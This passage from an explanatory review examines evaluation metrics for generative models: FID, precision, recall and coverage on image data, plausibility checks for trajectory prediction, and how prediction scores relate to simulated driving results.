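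They then distorted 5,000 photographs by adding increasing noise to a compressed version of each. The damage became visible, but with m = 3, precision stayed at 1.00 and recall at 0.99 or above. This was partly because the real set contained the original of each distorted image, so a distorted image counted as realistic as long as it was closer to its original than the original's third-nearest neighbour was. A generator that doesn't copy its training images would not have this advantage.

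In another test they scored real photographs as if a model had generated them:

| Real images in the "generated" set | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

A random subset of real images comes from the right distribution, so the correct distance is zero at every size. The table can therefore be read more simply as showing the error from estimating a mean and covariance with too few images. Vashist and colleagues instead take it to mean that a small subset of the data can achieve an excellent FID without covering the full distribution. The estimation error is almost exactly proportional to 1 divided by the number of images, so FID scores, like best-of-k scores, are comparable only if they use the same number of samples.

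At that rate, 100,000 real images would score about 0.4. Some recent models have reached 0.39 with 100,000 samples, after training directly on the Fréchet distance of the features that FID uses. The results for two models were very different:

| Model | Steps per image | FID | Fréchet distance, other features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | 99 | 1.65 | 79.9 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
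| JiT-H trained on FID features | 1 | 0.39 | 124.2 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 111.2 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| pMF-H trained on FID features | 1 | 0.39 | 68.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

For JiT-H, FID fell by three quarters while every other score got worse. Part of that decline may come from generating images in one step instead of 99. For pMF-H, which used one step both before and after training, every score improved. Training on FID can therefore help a model, but after such training, an FID of 0.39 is not enough to tell the model that improved from the one that got worse.

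As a replacement, Vashist and colleagues propose two average distances, one from each generated image to the nearest real one and the other from each real image to the nearest generated one. Both rose steadily with noise in the distortion test. The second is a best-of-k score, with the entire generated set as the k outputs. It fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the number of real photographs used as the "generated" set rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Vashist and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a denser set covers the data better, but it also means that the score improves when more samples are drawn from an unchanged distribution. A model can get a perfect score on the first distance by memorising real images.

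Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of measures, each with one for realism and one for diversity, on simple artificial data where the right answer is known. Their tables give 30 pass-or-fail results for each measure. The best realism measure, density, passed 18, and the best diversity measures, coverage and Recall Cover, passed 13 each. In one check, the real data had two clusters and the generated data had a single wide one stretched over both, much like a blurred forecast of the junction. All six diversity measures failed this check. None of the twelve measures detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the distances in the other dimensions outweigh it.

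Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that even comparisons between models need care because the size of the real dataset changes the scores. They concede that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Their checks are artificial and some won't matter for a given application, so it makes sense to find out which faults matter for that application and avoid measures that don't detect them.

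### Whether an output fits its own input

A generated set can match the real set perfectly even if every output is wrong for its input. Suppose half the junctions in a dataset have a sign that forces cars to turn left, and the other half have a sign that forces them to turn right. A model that confuses the signs sends every car the wrong way, but half its outputs are left turns and half are right turns, as in the real data. Its FID, precision, recall, density and coverage would be as good as a perfect model's. Best-of-k and the energy score compare each output with the reference for its own input, so they would detect the error.

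One remedy is to compare within groups of inputs. Vashist and colleagues do this for some image classes, measuring, for example, how far each generated cheeseburger is from the nearest real one. Grouping by class doesn't check whether the output matches finer details of the input.

Yan and colleagues ran a more direct test on molecules that appear in their data in two environments. They used their model to predict each molecule's shape in both environments, then compared each prediction with both reference shapes. For 142 molecules found both in water and in a vacuum, the predictions were 0.12 and 0.64 ångströms from the right references and more than 3 from the wrong ones. For 64 molecules found both in crystals and bound to proteins, they were 0.28 and 0.36 ångströms from the right references and 0.45 and 0.38 from the wrong ones. This difference is much smaller because the real shapes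 are similar in those two settings, so a model that follows its input should predict similar shapes for them.

### Plausibility checks

Some outputs are implausible whatever the recorded outcome was. A predicted path may take a car through a building, but this does not affect a best-of-6 score if one of the other five paths is accurate. Weng and colleagues' collision counts, described earlier, are one check for such outputs.

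Chen and colleagues count a vehicle's path as admissible if it passes three tests. Every point must be on a drivable surface, the final direction must be within 90 degrees of the lane's direction, and the acceleration along the path must be between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared. They added the direction test because older checks accept a car in the oncoming lane. On one of those older checks, all five models scored between 0.990 and 0.992, so it barely distinguished them.

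Across the three tests, TNT had the highest share of admissible paths, 86%, and HiVT the lowest, 81%, although HiVT was more accurate than TNT. TNT probably leads because it aims its paths at points on the centre lines of lanes. On hard turns with long paths, the shares fell to 80% for TNT and 71% for HiVT. On easy scenes, HiVT had the highest share.

The paper's figures for the separate tests are hard to reconcile with these. HiVT passes the direction test only 55% of the time, so it should pass all three tests no more often than that. The separate figures may come from a different selection or weighting of scenes, so the overall ranking is more useful than the breakdown.

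A model can pass all three tests by predicting that every car will continue gently along its lane. The tests also describe normal driving, but real drivers sometimes brake harder than 2 metres per second squared or cross into the wrong lane. A warning is most useful to a planner in those cases, but a predictor tuned to pass the tests would never give one. Scoring the recorded paths with the same tests would show how many failures to expect from a realistic model.

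### Prediction scores and driving results

A planner uses predictions to choose its vehicle's path, so the most direct test of the predictions is to let the planner drive with them. Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran this test in simulation with 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. Three predictors, MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer, each supplied six paths per vehicle to the same planner. The driving score combined safety (collisions), comfort (sudden changes in acceleration) and efficiency (travel time).

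For each predictor, Da and colleagues calculated the correlation between its prediction scores and the driving score. They reversed the sign of the errors, so a positive correlation means that better predictions go with better driving.

| Prediction score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (sign reversed) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| minFDE (sign reversed) | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
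| Spread (area) | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

In the first two rows, the car drove worse in scenes where the predictions were more accurate. Slow traffic probably explains this, because each correlation compares different scenes for one predictor. Vehicles in slow traffic barely move, so prediction errors are small, but the journey takes a long time, which lowers the driving score. The breakdown fits this explanation, since low errors went with low efficiency for all three predictors.

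The spread score is the area of an ellipse fitted to the predicted positions. More spread went with better driving for AutoBot and with worse driving for the other two, so the score alone does not indicate driving quality. Like other spread measures, it grows with added noise. It can also miss real alternatives. If six samples are split between exactly two endpoints, they lie on a line and the ellipse has zero area, even if the endpoints are 20 metres apart.

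The combined score is the method that Da and colleagues propose. A small network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, such as a busy intersection, and the score is

$$P\cdot\text{spread}-(1-P)\cdot\text{ADE}$$

They argue that diversity matters most in critical scenes and accuracy in simple ones. This score is the only one in the table with a positive correlation for all three predictors, but the correlations are weak, accounting for 3% to 7% of the variation in driving. Spread is never negative and the error term is never positive, so the score tends to be higher in scenes that the network rates as critical, whatever the predictor outputs. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between types of scene.

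The study gives good reason to doubt that a low minADE in a scene means good driving in that scene. It does not establish which score would identify the best predictor. That would require comparing the average driving results of many predictors on the same scenes, and three are too few for a reliable correlation.
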